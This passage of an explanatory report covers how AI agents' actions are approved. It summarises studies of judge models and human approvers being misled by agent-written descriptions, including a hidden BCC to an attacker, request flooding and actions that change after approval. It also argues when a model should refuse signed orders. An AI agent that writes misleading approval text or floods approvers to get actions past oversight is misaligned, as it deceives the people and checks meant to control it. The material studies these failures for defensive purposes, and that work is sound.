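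Whether a model approves an action also depends on what it is shown. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 current models approve or refuse other agents' actions. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the acting agent's description, and 98 per cent when trusted software showed them the details of the call. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as the user had asked, but added a blind copy to the attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description, which left out the copy, and all refused when they saw both recipients.

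With the trusted display, the models refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. Showing a payment's full details would reveal account 3321, but the judge would still need to know the hotel's real account to check it.

### What a person approves

People have the same problem when an agent controls what they read. A passkey on a phone can sign an approval, but it does not display what it signs, so the person relies on whatever the web page shows. European payment rules require the approval code to be linked to the amount and payee that the payer sees. Kodathala and colleagues apply this principle to agents with a gateway that turns the tool call into a canonical record and generates the approval screen from that record. The phone signs the record's hash, and the gateway carries out only the stored record.

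In tests with simulated rather than human approvers, false descriptions succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the approval text and 3 per cent when the gateway wrote it. An agent that flooded the approvers with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time. In four of the eight existing agent products where the researchers could check, the action could change after approval.

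A command can do more than its text suggests. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied this in Claude Code. A user had approved a command to save changes to a software project, but a script in the project automatically added other edited files. In 9 of 20 runs, the saved version included a change that the user had not meant to save. Wang's proposed token records the exact command, agent and session, which prevents reuse elsewhere, but it could not reliably stop these additions because the command had not changed. Wang planted the script, so this rate does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects.

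Frequent requests make careful reading less likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing such information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), technical users can judge the raw text of a command, but other users typically cannot.

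Sometimes the displayed action omits information the person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises this problem for tasks with several steps. For example, emailing a spreadsheet may look harmless to someone who does not know that the agent copied salaries into it an hour earlier. A signed approval is therefore weak evidence of understanding. *Anumati* (2026) says of recorded consent in general that it proves someone agreed to the terms, but not that they understood them.

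A useful approval screen for a hotel payment would show the amount, the account and whether the account matches the supplier register. The assistant should ask for approval only when software cannot settle the question, so that people have time to read what they approve.

### Whether to obey every authentic order

Suppose the payments agent receives a developer-tier order to pay a new supplier 40,000 euros tonight and leave the payment out of the monthly report. The order is correctly signed with finance's key and passes every check.

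There is a good case for obeying. A company needs its software to apply the company's rules, and finance may have a legitimate reason for secrecy that the agent does not know. Discretion also gives attackers another target. If a good argument can persuade the agent to disobey finance, the hotel can put that argument in its invoice, for example by claiming that the 500-euro limit is illegal.

A valid signature does not establish that the key's rightful holder signed the message, because the key may have been stolen. Ghosh points out that the receiver treats anyone who holds a trusted key as the signer. The rightful holder can also misuse the key. If the finance director owns the new supplier, revocation lists and protected hardware will not help, because the authorized person is using the key in the normal way.

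Published rules for models require them to refuse some authentic instructions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model would refuse a genuine developer order to help build a bomb, because a root-level rule forbids it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse even Anthropic if the company requests something seriously unethical, and should stop helping if there is strong evidence that someone has stolen the model or compromised the chain of authority. Claude should also be more cautious about instructions that loosen its behavior than about those that make it more careful.

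These exceptions leave most ordinary business orders in force, and a simple calculation suggests why. Let *p* be the share of signed orders that are illegitimate, *L* the loss from obeying one, and *C* the cost of wrongly refusing a legitimate order. If the model refuses a fraction *f* of illegitimate orders and *g* of legitimate ones, discretion is worthwhile when:

p × f × L > (1 − p) × g × C

Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegitimate, and the model refuses half of the illegitimate orders and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. If each mistaken refusal costs 20 euros, letting the model refuse orders saves money only when an illegitimate order would cost more than about 4,000 euros. The figures are invented, but they show why a model should reserve refusal for serious harm. An attacker who can persuade the model to refuse legitimate orders raises *g*, the rate of mistaken refusals, and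 weakens the case for discretion.

The company can handle many of the remaining cases with fixed rules outside the model. It could require a second, independent approver for payments above 5,000 euros and a day's delay for new suppliers. The finance director could then not complete the 40,000-euro payment alone, and the agent would not have to guess the motive. If the model refuses an order, the harness should report the refusal to someone other than the signer. One signature could still be enough to stop a payment, because a false stop order would usually cause only a delay.
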